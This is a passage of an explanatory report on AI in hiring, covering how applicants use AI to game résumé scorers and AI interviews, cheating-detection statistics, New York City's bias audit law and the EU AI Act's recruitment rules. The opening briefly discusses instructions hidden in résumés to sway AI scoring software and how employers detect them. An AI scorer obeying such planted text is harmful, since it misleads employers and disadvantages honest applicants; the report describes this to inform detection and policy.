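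These were short, simple résumés, and many scorers would discard a stray instruction while sorting the text into fields. The applicant also risks being caught, because the instruction stays in the file. An employer can find it by comparing the text the software extracts with what appears on the page, as hireEZ now does.

### Help with an interview

An applicant can finish a résumé in advance, but has to answer an interviewer's questions on the spot. Applicants can use AI to prepare for the interview, to help them during it, or to take it in their place.

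Rehearsal is the least controversial kind of AI help. *PolyInterview* (Wen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a practice system that reads the job description and the applicant's CV, asks spoken questions through an animated interviewer, follows up on the answers, and comments on their content and delivery. Users had run 1,564 sessions on 101 accounts. Some AI interviewers, such as micro1's, include practice interviews. Practice helps people who have no one to coach them, but Kamerlin and Ratcliff (2025), in *Using AI to prepare for academic interviews*, write from their experience on university hiring committees that relying too much on AI preparation can harm a candidate's chances.

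During an interview, a live answer assistant turns the interviewer's speech into text, generates a reply and displays it for the applicant to read aloud, according to Built In, a technology jobs site.

Impersonation means that someone else takes the interview in the applicant's place. *Do Cheaters Prosper?*, a Hirevue white paper (Papa and Cornell, 2025), says that some employers have interviewed one person several times and then had a different person turn up for work. AI makes this easier by generating a false face or voice.

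Applicants can also send an AI in their place. *What happens when an AI interviewer meets AI interviewee?* (Cawley, 2026) reported in October on a YouTuber who set up such an interview. This one stunt shows that it is possible, but not that employers often face it.

### How common cheating is

Estimates of AI use in job interviews range from under 1% to almost 40%, and most come from companies with something to sell. HCAMag's *1 in 5 employees admit to using AI in job interviews* reports that 20% of 3,617 people polled by Blind, an anonymous network for professionals, said they had secretly used AI during an interview. More than half said it had become the norm.

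The highest figure comes from Fabric, which sells AI interviews with built-in cheating detection. *State of AI Interview Cheating in 2026* (Vijayvergiya, 2026) reports that Fabric's software flagged 38.5% of 19,368 interviews between July 2025 and January 2026. Fabric flags anyone its software rates as more than 40% likely to have cheated, so the figure may include some people who, by that rating, were probably honest.

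Fabric says it detects 85% of cheaters but not how often it flags honest applicants. If it wrongly flags 5% of honest applicants, about 42% of all applicants cheated. If it wrongly flags 30%, only about 15% did. The false-flag rate probably isn't 30% for every job, because Fabric flagged only 12% of applicants for sales roles. But it flagged 48% for technical roles, where applicants may pause and look around the screen more while working through a problem, which could set off the detector.

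Hirevue's figures are much lower. In early 2024 the company compared 1,000 transcribed answers and found that fewer than 1% closely matched another applicant's. This method catches people who share a script, but it would miss most people who use a chatbot, because a chatbot can word its answer differently each time. Average scores also did not rise after ChatGPT appeared, which suggests that few applicants were gaining much from it at the time. However, Vijayvergiya says stable versions of the new live assistants arrived only in late 2025.

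GCheck, which sells background checks, surveyed 1,500 American workers. Of these, 403 said they had used AI during a live interview, and 51.1% of those 403 said they had also used an AI avatar. This would mean that about one in seven American workers has used an avatar, which is hard to believe.

ace.media reports a survey of employers by Clevry, an assessment company, in which 62% of respondents believed candidates were using AI to cheat but only 26% had seen evidence of candidates manipulating results. Clevry's chief scientist thinks cheating is fairly rare. The evidence doesn't settle how common it is, though a rate of a few per cent now looks too low for remote technical interviews.

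### Whether the help works

In an early experiment on interviewing.io, a job interview preparation site, candidates used ChatGPT to answer coding questions. The professional interviewers did not know that the test was about cheating, according to IT Services Circle's *How Hard Is It to Cheat with ChatGPT in Technical Interviews?*. *Study shows pitfalls of using AI to cheat in job interview exams* reports that ChatGPT's answers were good enough to fool them.

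Early versions of ChatGPT did less well on broader questions. *Can ChatGPT outperform a neurosurgical trainee?* compared it with eight human candidates, and it came seventh of the nine, scoring 41.7 out of 60 against the winner's 50.3. Papa and Cornell found that Hirevue's AI scorer usually gave GPT-3.5 average marks, although it sometimes gave the top mark when GPT-3.5 had better instructions. Current models would probably do better on both tests.

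Of the applicants Fabric flagged, 61% scored above the pass mark. This does not show that cheating raised their scores, since some might have passed anyway. Vijayvergiya advises employers to be suspicious of perfect answers. If Fabric's detector also treats such answers as suspicious, doing well makes an applicant more likely to be flagged.

Adaptive follow-up questions might expose an applicant who is reading out answers. *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (2026) argues that questions about a candidate's own decisions give better evidence of who did the thinking. This is convincing when the interviewer can check the reply against something, such as code the candidate has just written, but less convincing for past experience. If an AI interviewer asks an applicant how many drivers she managed, an AI assistant running during the interview can pick up the question and suggest "twelve",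 which the interviewer cannot check.

This weakens one of the main advantages of an AI interview over a résumé scorer. In micro1's interviews, about 21% of applicants could not show a skill they had listed, and a live assistant could hide that. None of these tests measured how well follow-up questions work against assistants. To find out, researchers could give a random half of participants an assistant, ask a random half of each group follow-up questions, and compare the scores.

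### Detecting AI use

In *Four Years of GenAI* (2026), only 27% of the hiring professionals surveyed were very or extremely confident that they could distinguish AI-assisted work from a candidate's own skills. Some companies, including micro1, therefore use a proctoring score, a software estimate of whether an applicant followed the rules.

Even an accurate cheating detector can flag many honest people. Suppose 1,000 applicants take an AI interview and 10% of them cheat. The detector catches 80% of the cheaters and wrongly flags 5% of the honest applicants. It flags 80 cheaters and 45 honest applicants, so 36% of those it flags are honest (45 ÷ 125). It misses the other 20 cheaters. If only 2% cheat, the same detector flags 16 cheaters and 49 honest applicants, so 75% of those it flags are honest.

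An employer can reasonably use a flag as a reason to hold a second interview. Rejecting every flagged applicant would be unfair, and the errors might affect some groups more than others. Fabric's detector uses gaze and response times, among other signals. Someone who stutters, looks away to think or translates each question before answering could look unusual on both. Vijayvergiya gives no error rates for disabled applicants or for people speaking a second language.

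Typed answers are no easier to check. *Distinguishing Between AI-Generated and Human-Written Electronic Residency Application Service (ERAS) Personal Statements* describes a detector that rated a statement written before AI writing tools existed as 20% AI-generated. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that detectors easily caught simple uses of AI but did little better than chance when an AI agent answered a whole survey as one consistent person. Combining several clues from the agent's behaviour worked better. The same agent could presumably take a text-only job interview, where nobody sees or hears the applicant.

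### Other ways to respond

Identity checks work against impersonation. Hirevue can take pictures during an interview, so a reviewer can check that the same person is there throughout and an employer can compare the pictures with whoever turns up later. These checks do little against live AI assistants, because the right person is in front of the camera.

Meeting applicants in person rules out most forms of cheating. Deloitte announced in September 2024 that it was bringing back face-to-face interviews for graduates and apprentices in Britain, according to Fortune (2024). But applicants then have to travel, and the employer loses much of the time and money that an AI interviewer saves. Many employers reserve in-person interviews for the final round, which limits the travel and expense but doesn't help honest applicants who lost their places to cheats in earlier rounds.

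Employers can also give applicants less time to get help by asking for an immediate answer and allowing no retakes. Papa and Cornell advise against doing this routinely, although their company sells the feature. Research they cite suggests that time pressure makes applicants more likely to misrepresent their skills. Requiring immediate answers also penalises disabled applicants who need more time.

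A more promising approach is to allow AI and test how well applicants use it. *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* suggests assessing how candidates break down a problem, check the AI's output, fix its mistakes and explain the result. This makes more sense for programmers, who will use AI at work, than for dispatch supervisors, who have to calm angry drivers without its help. Some of the employers in *Four Years of GenAI* have kept AI out of interviews and moved from technical questions to system design and critical thinking.

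### Whether using AI to answer an AI is cheating

Employers disagree about whether applicants' use of AI is acceptable. Lindsey Zuloaga, Hirevue's chief data scientist, told Entrepreneur that some customers consider ChatGPT "just part of the developer's toolbox". Papa and Cornell show how hard it is to draw a line, using examples that each go only a little further than the last: practising with a career coach, looking up advice on Google, making notes from it, keeping the notes open during the interview, and asking ChatGPT for an answer while the interviewer waits.

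The main argument for letting applicants use AI in interviews is that a company that uses it to ask the questions, and perhaps to grade the answers, is in a poor position to forbid it. One applicant told Sakib and colleagues that using AI was sometimes about "surviving a system that already feels stacked against you". AI can also help people who have the right skills but weak English, or no friends in the profession to advise them. If the job allows AI, an interview without it may test the wrong skills.

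Critics can reply that an AI interviewer deceives nobody if it introduces itself as an AI, but an applicant who secretly reads out a chatbot's answers is claiming knowledge she may not have, however the employer behaves. This harms other applicants as well as the employer. If Pruitt gets the last place on the shortlist this way, she takes it from someone who may have answered honestly and had no say in how the company runs its interviews.

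This last point makes it hard to defend secret help when the employer has clearly banned it. If the employer has said nothing, applicants may honestly disagree about what is allowed, and those who use less help may lose to those who use more. Zuloaga suggests that employers tell applicants what they expect, for example that applicants may prepare with ChatGPT but should speak from their own experience. Some help should be acceptable under any rule, such as software that reads out the typed words of an applicant who stutters, because the words are her own and she isn't misleading anyone about her ability.

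### What gaming costs the applicant

| | Résumé scorer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A few minutes with a chatbot | The whole interview, unless an AI attends |
| Money | Often nothing | About $20 to $50 a month for a live assistant |
| Repeating it for another employer | Quick | A new interview each time, unless employers share recordings |
| Evidence left behind | The file | A recording, a transcript and perhaps a proctoring score |
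| Next test of the same claims | Usually an interview | A later interview or the job itself |

An applicant who spends two minutes tailoring each résumé with a chatbot could produce 100 in a little over three hours. A hundred interviews of 35 minutes, about the length of micro1's, would take 58 hours even if an AI assistant supplied every answer live. AI interviews are therefore much harder to game in bulk. However, honest applicants have to spend the same time on them, and any identity checks or extra rounds add to it.

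An interview takes strong and weak applicants about the same time, so its length alone does not separate them. Weak applicants find it harder to answer well, but using an AI assistant during the interview narrows that gap, just as chatbots did for cover letters. If applicants could send an AI to the interview in their place, they would also save the time, and an employer might receive as many interviews as it now receives résumés.

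## New York City's bias audit law

Applicants can rarely tell how software scored them, let alone whether it treated other groups differently. The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* is meant to make some of this information public. It bars employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), a report by the New York City Public Advocate, calls it the first law of its kind in the country.

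The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since 5 July 2023. It wrote two drafts of the detailed rules before adopting the final version, published as *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

### Which tools count

The law applies to an "automated employment decision tool", which is software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a simplified output, such as a score, ranking, tag or recommendation. The software is covered only when an employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in screening people for a job or promotion.

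The rules define that phrase narrowly. A tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person. A computer must also have helped to choose the tool's inputs and how much each one counts.

That last condition could exempt the simplest résumé scorers. The parcel company in the earlier example set the points for each requirement itself, so the law probably doesn't apply if its software only looks for keywords and adds up the points. But the law probably does apply if a language model judges how well Joanne Pruitt meets each requirement, because the model's training determined which parts of her résumé affect the grade.

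| Product | Simplified output | Does the law apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé scorer | Score or ranking | Yes, if a computer helped set the inputs and weights and the employer relies on the output heavily enough |
| AI interviewer that scores answers | Score or grade | Yes, on the same conditions |
| AI interviewer that only asks questions and transcribes the answers | None | Probably not |

New York City's rules exclude software that transcribes a video or audio interview. PSG's voice agent left the scoring to recruiters, so it would probably have been exempt if the company had used it in New York. But an AI interviewer like this chooses the follow-up questions, which can affect how good an applicant looks in the transcript.

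Small additions could make the law apply to such a product. The rules list assigning a skill or trait to a candidate as an example of simplified output, so a label such as "strong communicator" counts. An agent that ends the call when an applicant fails a requirement is arguably classifying that applicant. It is less clear whether a written summary without grades counts as simplified output, since the rules don't mention summaries.

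### When a person makes the decision

A tool is not exempt just because a person makes the final decision. According to DCWP's list of frequently asked questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law covers screening at any point in the hiring process. If software rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants and a manager chooses among the rest, the employer needs an audit.

However, the employer can avoid the law by giving the software's output less weight. Suppose a recruiter bases 50% of the decision on an AI interview score and 50% on her own reading of the résumé. The law appears not to apply because the score doesn't outweigh the other criterion, but it would apply if the score counted for 51%. The law might not apply even if an AI résumé score replaced the recruiter's reading, since the two scores would have equal weight. DCWP could reasonably treat them as one automated output,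 but the rules do not address this case.

Few recruiters assign exact weights, and they may not know how much a score influences them. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, people largely followed biased AI advice that they were free to ignore. An employer could honestly believe that its recruiters treat a score as one factor among many when the score determines most of their decisions.

### What the auditor calculates

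If a tool selects applicants or sorts them into groups, the auditor calculates selection rates. If it scores them, the auditor calculates scoring rates, based on the median score of the whole sample:

- Selection rate = people in a group who advance ÷ people in that group who applied
- Scoring rate = people in a group who score above the median ÷ people in that group with a score
- Impact ratio = a group's rate ÷ the highest rate of any group

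The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, which can reveal gaps that don't appear in the broader groups. In DCWP's invented example of a "culture fit" scorer, the impact ratio is 0.82 for women but 0.33 for Asian women, because only 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men.

Combined groups can also be very small. DCWP's other example has 17 Native American women, of whom seven advance, for an impact ratio of 0.79. If one more advanced, the ratio would rise to 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still report the category's size and rate.

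The scoring rate is also weak because it ignores how far above the median people score. If 100 women and 100 men apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.0. But if those 50 women score just above the median and those 50 men far above it, the top 20 might include only 4 women. An employer that interviews those 20 selects 4% of the women and 16% of the men, a ratio of 0.25. Holistic AI, a company that commented on the draft rules, warned DCWP that scores clustered around two different values could make the measure misleading. Its comment appears on the city's page for the rules, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

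Tied scores are also a problem for the scoring rate. In the test of nine language models that graded interview answers, 77% of the ratings were "leaning hire". If an employer's applicants got grades in those proportions, "leaning hire" would be the median, and the scoring rate would count only the 9% or so who were graded higher.

### Who counts as an applicant

Suppose an employer invites 1,000 female and 1,000 male job applicants to an AI interview. The interview deters more women than men, as one-way interviews did in Avery and colleagues' trial, but the software passes the same share of the women and men it scores.

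| | Women | Men | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Completed the interview | 400 | 500 | |
| Passed | 80 | 100 | |
| Pass rate among those who completed it | 20% | 20% | 1.0 |
| Pass rate among those invited | 8% | 10% | 0.8 |

The rules suggest using the lower ratio. They describe the selection rate as the number of people who move forward divided by the number "who applied for a position", and all 2,000 people applied. But the rate only "may be calculated" this way, and the rules do not mention people who drop out. An auditor who receives only the seller's records of completed interviews could easily report a ratio of 1.0.

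If the auditor uses scoring rates instead, the result almost certainly won't reflect attrition, because people who never finished the interview have no score. If the women and men who finished score similarly, about half of each group will be above the median, and the ratio will again be 1.0.

This problem hardly affects résumé scorers, which can score everyone who uploads a résumé. The audits required by the law are therefore more complete for résumé scoring than for AI interviewing. The rules could fix this by requiring employers to report how many people in each group they invited to an interview and how many completed it.

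### Whose data the auditor uses

An audit must normally use records of how the tool assessed real applicants, and these may come from several employers. An employer can rely on pooled data if it has contributed its own records or has never used the tool. According to DCWP, the employers need not be hiring for the same kind of job. Pooling is convenient for small employers, but it can hide bias in particular jobs, as it did with pymetrics.

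Auditors may not guess anyone's race or sex, for example from a name. Applicants who don't state theirs go into an "unknown" category, and the auditor reports only how many there are. This avoids wrong guesses, but it can leave most applicants out of the comparison, as it would have at pymetrics, where most people did not report their race.

If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use test data. DCWP sets no standard for the data or for statistical significance. Test data is easy to make for a résumé scorer, since an auditor can put different names on the same résumés. For an AI interviewer, the auditor would need people to take the interviews, software to play the applicants, or a set of existing transcripts, though using transcripts would not test the conversation.

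The auditor must have no job with the employer or seller and no financial interest in either. But DCWP does not approve auditors, and the seller may arrange the audit. One commenter on the draft rules warned that auditors might favour large clients because auditing is an unregulated business.

### What the audit leaves out

The required calculations cover only sex, race and ethnicity, not age, disability, religion, accent or first language. An AI interviewer could therefore give low scores to nearly everyone who stutters and still have perfect impact ratios. A gap between native and non-native speakers would show up only if it coincided with a racial or ethnic one.

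The audit also doesn't test whether the scores predict job performance, whether the same answers would get the same score twice, or whether the speech recognition works, so a tool that scored applicants at random would tend to do well on it.

Each audit covers one tool, although employers may use several in a row. Suppose women pass a résumé scorer at 0.85 times the men's rate, then pass an AI interview at 0.85 times the rate of the men who reach it. Each ratio is above 0.8, but women pass both stages at only 0.72 times the men's rate.

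The law also sets no pass mark. Employers must publish the results, but DCWP confirms that the law does not require them to act on them. An employer could post the impact ratio of 0.33 from the "culture fit" example and keep using the tool. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, and the published figures could help someone bring a claim under them.

A federal change could also affect which groups the audit covers. The city takes its race and sex categories from the EEO-1, a form on which larger private employers report the make-up of their workforce. In July 2026, the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted to propose abolishing the form, according to *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* (Paretti, Gokturk and Goldstein, 2026). If the commission does abolish it, the city may have to write its own categories.

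### What applicants learn

Before using a tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. The summary includes the date, the source of the data, each group's number of applicants, rates and impact ratio, and the number of people in the unknown category.

The employer must also tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use such a tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group that had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year, objected that the wait would delay urgent hiring. But an employer can post one general notice on its careers page, wait ten business days, and then use the tool for any later vacancy. This makes hiring quicker, but applicants may never see the notice.

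The notice must explain how to request a different selection process or a disability accommodation. Under DCWP's rules, employers do not have to provide a different process, although some summaries of the law describe the request provision as a right to opt out. A deaf applicant who needs captions has to rely on disability law.

Applicants can also ask in writing what type of data the tool collects, where it comes from and how long the employer keeps it. They have no right under this law to see their score or learn why they were rejected.

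If an employer gives no notice, an applicant may not know there is anything to complain about. This is a bigger problem with résumé scorers than with AI interviews, because people who talk to an AI interviewer know that software was involved. DCWP asks people filing a complaint for the name and type of the tool, but the notice does not have to name the tool.

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of using a tool without an audit is a separate violation, so 30 days could cost up to $44,000. Each missing notice is also a separate violation, so failing to notify 1,000 applicants could in theory cost $500,000 even at $500 each. The law makes the employer responsible, not the company that built the tool.

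### How few employers posted audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to applicants from 13.

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used hiring software, and others may have decided that their software had too little influence on hiring decisions for the law to apply. In iHire's surveys, 14.7% of American employers used AI in recruiting in 2024, which would be about 57 of the 391. But that figure includes uses the law doesn't cover, such as writing job advertisements. Without access to an employer's hiring process, outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation, an uncertainty the researchers call "null compliance".

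### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's first two years of enforcement, from July 2023 to June 2025. The review concluded that the agency had no effective system for enforcing the law, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

DCWP had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Nobody has established that all 17 were violations, but the difference suggests DCWP's checks were superficial. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the agency had not used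 its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether a company had complied.

The choice of companies was an even bigger limitation. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits. Checking them could reveal a bad audit but could not catch an employer that had ignored the law.

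DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations but received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's information line, and 75% of their calls never reached the agency. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

Mayuga, the previous commissioner, had described some of the obstacles to the City Council in June 2025, before the review came out. She testified that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed. The agency was taking an "education-first approach".

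DCWP told the Comptroller that there was no evidence of widespread violations, but this is weak reassurance because the agency rarely looked for them and its complaint line did not work. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and more thorough reviews of audits. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had found.

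### Enforcement in 2026

Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP's commissioner under Mayor Zohran Mamdani. By April, Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) was advising companies to reassess how they comply with city law. In the autumn, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

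The agency also has more money and staff than before, and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, names algorithmic decision-making as one of Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

The rules do not appear to have changed. In late August, DCWP's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, showed no amendment. The proposed rules that WilmerHale highlighted in November concerned hidden fees and AI chatbots.

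The cases DCWP has announced under Levine mostly concern other laws. It won more than $2.3 million in settlements from Walgreens and three other companies for breaking rules on work schedules and paid time off, according to Law360's *NYC Hits Walgreens, 3 Others With $2.3M In Worker Pay Fines*. DCWP does not appear to have announced a penalty or lawsuit under Local Law 144 in 2026, though it could be investigating companies privately.

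DCWP's action most closely related to hiring software was a campaign against employment agencies that prey on job seekers. In February, DCWP (2026) announced inspections across the city and sent compliance notices to more than 270 agencies. Local Law 144 applies to employment agencies as well as employers, so inspectors could use the same visits to ask whether an agency screens applicants with software and, if it does, request its bias audit.

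## The EU AI Act's rules for recruitment

Under the European Union's AI Act, the rules for a tool depend first on its purpose, whereas New York's law applies only if an employer relies heavily enough on the tool's output. The Act took effect in August 2024, but its rules apply in stages, and most of those for hiring software do not apply yet. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the changes lawmakers made in July 2026.

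The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops and markets an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. In hiring, the provider is usually the seller and the deployer is usually the employer. The Act also covers companies outside the EU if their system's output is used in the EU, so an American seller has to comply when an employer in Dublin uses its scores.

### Why both tools are high-risk

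Apart from the practices it bans, the EU AI Act regulates high-risk systems most strictly. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including AI intended for recruiting or selecting people, such as by targeting job advertisements, filtering applications or evaluating candidates. This covers résumé scorers, which filter applications, and AI interviewers that evaluate candidates by grading their answers.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published for consultation on 19 May 2026, confirm this reading. They give the example of software that scores applicants' written or spoken answers and ranks the applicants for the next stage. A footnote adds that such a system might talk with the applicant through an avatar. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, points out that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can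 settle what the Act means.

The software remains high-risk even if a person makes the final decision, because the guidelines require only that it appreciably influence that decision. An AI interview score that counts for half of a recruiter's decision may fall outside New York's law, but it would still be high-risk in the EU.

The simplest résumé scorers may fall outside the Act, because it defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its output. If Joanne Pruitt's parcel company chose the keywords and their points, and the software only adds up the points, the software arguably infers nothing. According to the draft guidelines, the recruitment entry does not cover tools that help applicants tailor their own CVs, because the employer does not control those tools.

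### The exception for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence decisions. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions, or prepare for an assessment. The European Commission's examples include scheduling interviews, checking a professional licence against an official register, and organising the contents of CVs in a searchable database.

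The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about them, such as how well they are likely to perform at work. Predicting from a degree who will do the job well is profiling, though sorting degrees into standard categories need not be. Scoring résumés and grading interviews are both profiling, so a seller cannot exempt either by calling it a small or preparatory part of the process.

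### An interviewer that only collects answers

The rules are harder to apply to a voice agent like PSG's, which asks the questions and leaves the scoring to recruiters. Its seller could argue that transcribing speech is a narrow procedural task, like converting a file, and that collecting answers is preparation for a recruiter's assessment. The argument is fairly convincing for a one-way interview with fixed questions and no grades.

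The case for the exception is less convincing for an AI interviewer that asks adaptive follow-ups. The software has to assess whether Pruitt has said enough about running a shift before it moves on, and the result affects what the recruiter later reads. The European Commission says the exception must be interpreted narrowly and that a preparatory task must not evaluate the individual case. If the follow-ups depend on a running estimate of the applicant's ability, as in one version of Stuart and colleagues' interviewer, the system is probably profiling her.

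Other features could also rule out the exception. An agent that ends the call when an applicant fails a requirement is filtering applicants, and a summary that describes an applicant's skills may amount to an evaluation. Selling the interviewing and grading tools as separate products would not preserve the exception if they work together, because together they count as one system under the guidelines.

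The guidelines have no example of an AI interviewer that only collects answers, so regulators could decide either way on whether the exception covers one. The seller first decides this for itself, and must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. According to Cooley, another law firm, the Commission proposed ending this registration, but lawmakers kept it in a simpler form, so regulators and applicants will be able to see which sellers have claimed the exception.

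### Who has to do what

The Act states its duties in general terms. The last two columns of the table suggest what they would involve in practice.

| Duty | Who bears it | For a résumé score | For an interview transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manage risks | Provider | Test for parsing errors and unfair penalties, such as for career breaks | Test for misheard words, interrupted answers and unequal follow-ups |
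| Use suitable data | Provider | Résumés like those of the people it will score | Speech from people with a similar range of accents and speech disabilities |
| Make logging possible | Provider | Record the software version, the input and the score | Also record the questions, the follow-ups and any technical failures |
| Declare accuracy | Provider | Report how well scores match a suitable benchmark | Report transcription errors separately from grading errors |
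| Allow human oversight | Provider designs it, deployer staffs it | Let a reviewer compare the score with the résumé | Let a reviewer check the transcript against the recording |
| Follow the instructions and monitor the system | Deployer | Use the scorer only for suitable jobs | Also use it only in suitable languages and settings |
| Keep logs for at least six months | Whichever of them controls the logs | Keep the scoring record | Keep the record of the conversation and the scoring |
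| Tell applicants | Deployer | Say that AI helps to assess applications | Say that AI helps to assess answers |

AI interviews need more testing than résumé scoring because errors can enter at more points. The provider's instructions to employers must describe the system's accuracy, including, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. An obvious figure to include would be its performance for non-native speakers, which is missing from Hirevue's public statement on recorded interviews. But applicants have no right to see these instructions.

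The provider must also examine its data for bias that could lead to illegal discrimination, which in the EU includes discrimination by age or disability. This duty is broader than New York's audit, but the Act sets no formula for the examination and does not require the provider to publish the results. For recruitment software, the provider assesses its own compliance, with no outside auditor. It may use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias.

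High-risk systems must also meet EU accessibility requirements. Where those requirements apply to an interview platform, the seller as well as the employer could be responsible for missing captions like the ones D.K. described.

The logging rules cover events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but they do not clearly require anyone to keep the full interview transcript. An employer might therefore keep a record that the software asked nine questions and gave a grade of 2, but delete the answers. A deleted résumé is easier to replace, since the applicant probably still has a copy.

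Employers must assign oversight of the system to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and the system must let them override its output. The Act includes a warning about automation bias, the tendency to trust software too much, which was strong in Wilson and colleagues' experiment. The Act does not require anyone to read every transcript.

An employer can become a provider without writing any code. Under Article 25, anyone who puts an ordinary AI system to a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. This would include a recruiter who starts using a general-purpose chatbot to grade interview transcripts. An employer also takes on these duties if it puts its own name on a vendor's AI interviewer.

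For most of these duties, a breach can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. Applicants can also complain to the national authority that supervises AI systems.

### The applicant's right to an explanation

Under Article 86, a person can ask an employer that deploys a high-risk AI system to explain a decision based on the system's output. The right applies when the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

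If the parcel company scored Pruitt's résumé, it might tell her that she got 65 against a cut-off of 70, with no points for weekend availability. She could then see that she had left it off her résumé. A useful explanation of an interview grade would need to identify the answers that led to it. If the company quoted her as saying "tele magic", she could point out that she had said "telematics". Article 86 does not mention transcripts, but data protection law lets people request a copy of their personal data, which should normally include their recorded answers.

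### When the rules apply

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed them for recruitment systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Parliament approved the change on 16 June and the Council, which represents national governments, on 29 June. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

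| Rule | Résumé scorer | AI interviewer | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions | Hardly relevant | Yes | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people they are dealing with AI | No | Yes | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties | Yes | Yes, if it evaluates applicants | 2 December 2027 |

The Omnibus did not postpone the right to an explanation, which is in a different part of the Act. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027, so an applicant would probably struggle to use the right before then.

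### Systems already on the market

Many systems will be exempt from the high-risk duties even after that date. The Act will cover a high-risk system that was already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain that this applies to a whole type and model. A seller that supplies one employer in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same unchanged product to others for years without new obligations. Employers that use it are exempt too, so their applicants would not get the Act's notice or explanation. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

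This exemption will probably last longer for résumé scorers than for AI interviewers. A keyword scorer can run unchanged for a decade, but an AI interviewer depends on language and speech models that their makers regularly replace. The Act does not specify whether replacing the language model is a significant design change. There is a good case that it is, since two versions of GPT-5.4 consistently graded some of the same interview answers differently, but sellers have an incentive to call it routine maintenance.

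### Talking to an AI

If an AI system interacts directly with people, Article 50 requires its provider to design it so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Cooley confirms that the Omnibus did not change the start date of 2 August 2026. The law firm Cobalt notes that the Commission has published guidelines on the duty. PSG's voice agent, which introduced itself as an AI at the start of each call, would comply.

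The EU AI Act's duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI does not apply to a résumé scorer, because it does not interact with anyone. The duty probably does not apply to software that grades a one-way interview after the applicant has finished, either. In a live interview, the provider has to reveal only that the interviewer is an AI, so an applicant may not learn that it is also grading her. The separate duty to tell her that a high-risk system is helping to assess her starts in December 2027.

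The Act also appears to require providers of AI interviewers with a synthetic voice or face to mark the audio and video as AI-generated, in a form that software can detect. Providers whose systems were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

### Inferring emotions

The Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices, the workplace includes recruitment, so the ban protects applicants as well as employees. It also applies to systems that were already in use when it took effect, and companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

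The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. Software that detects a tremor in Pruitt's voice and labels her nervous would be illegal. Software that rates her enthusiasm from the words in her transcript would probably escape the ban, but it would still be high-risk. Software may also detect that someone is smiling, as long as it does not infer that she is happy.

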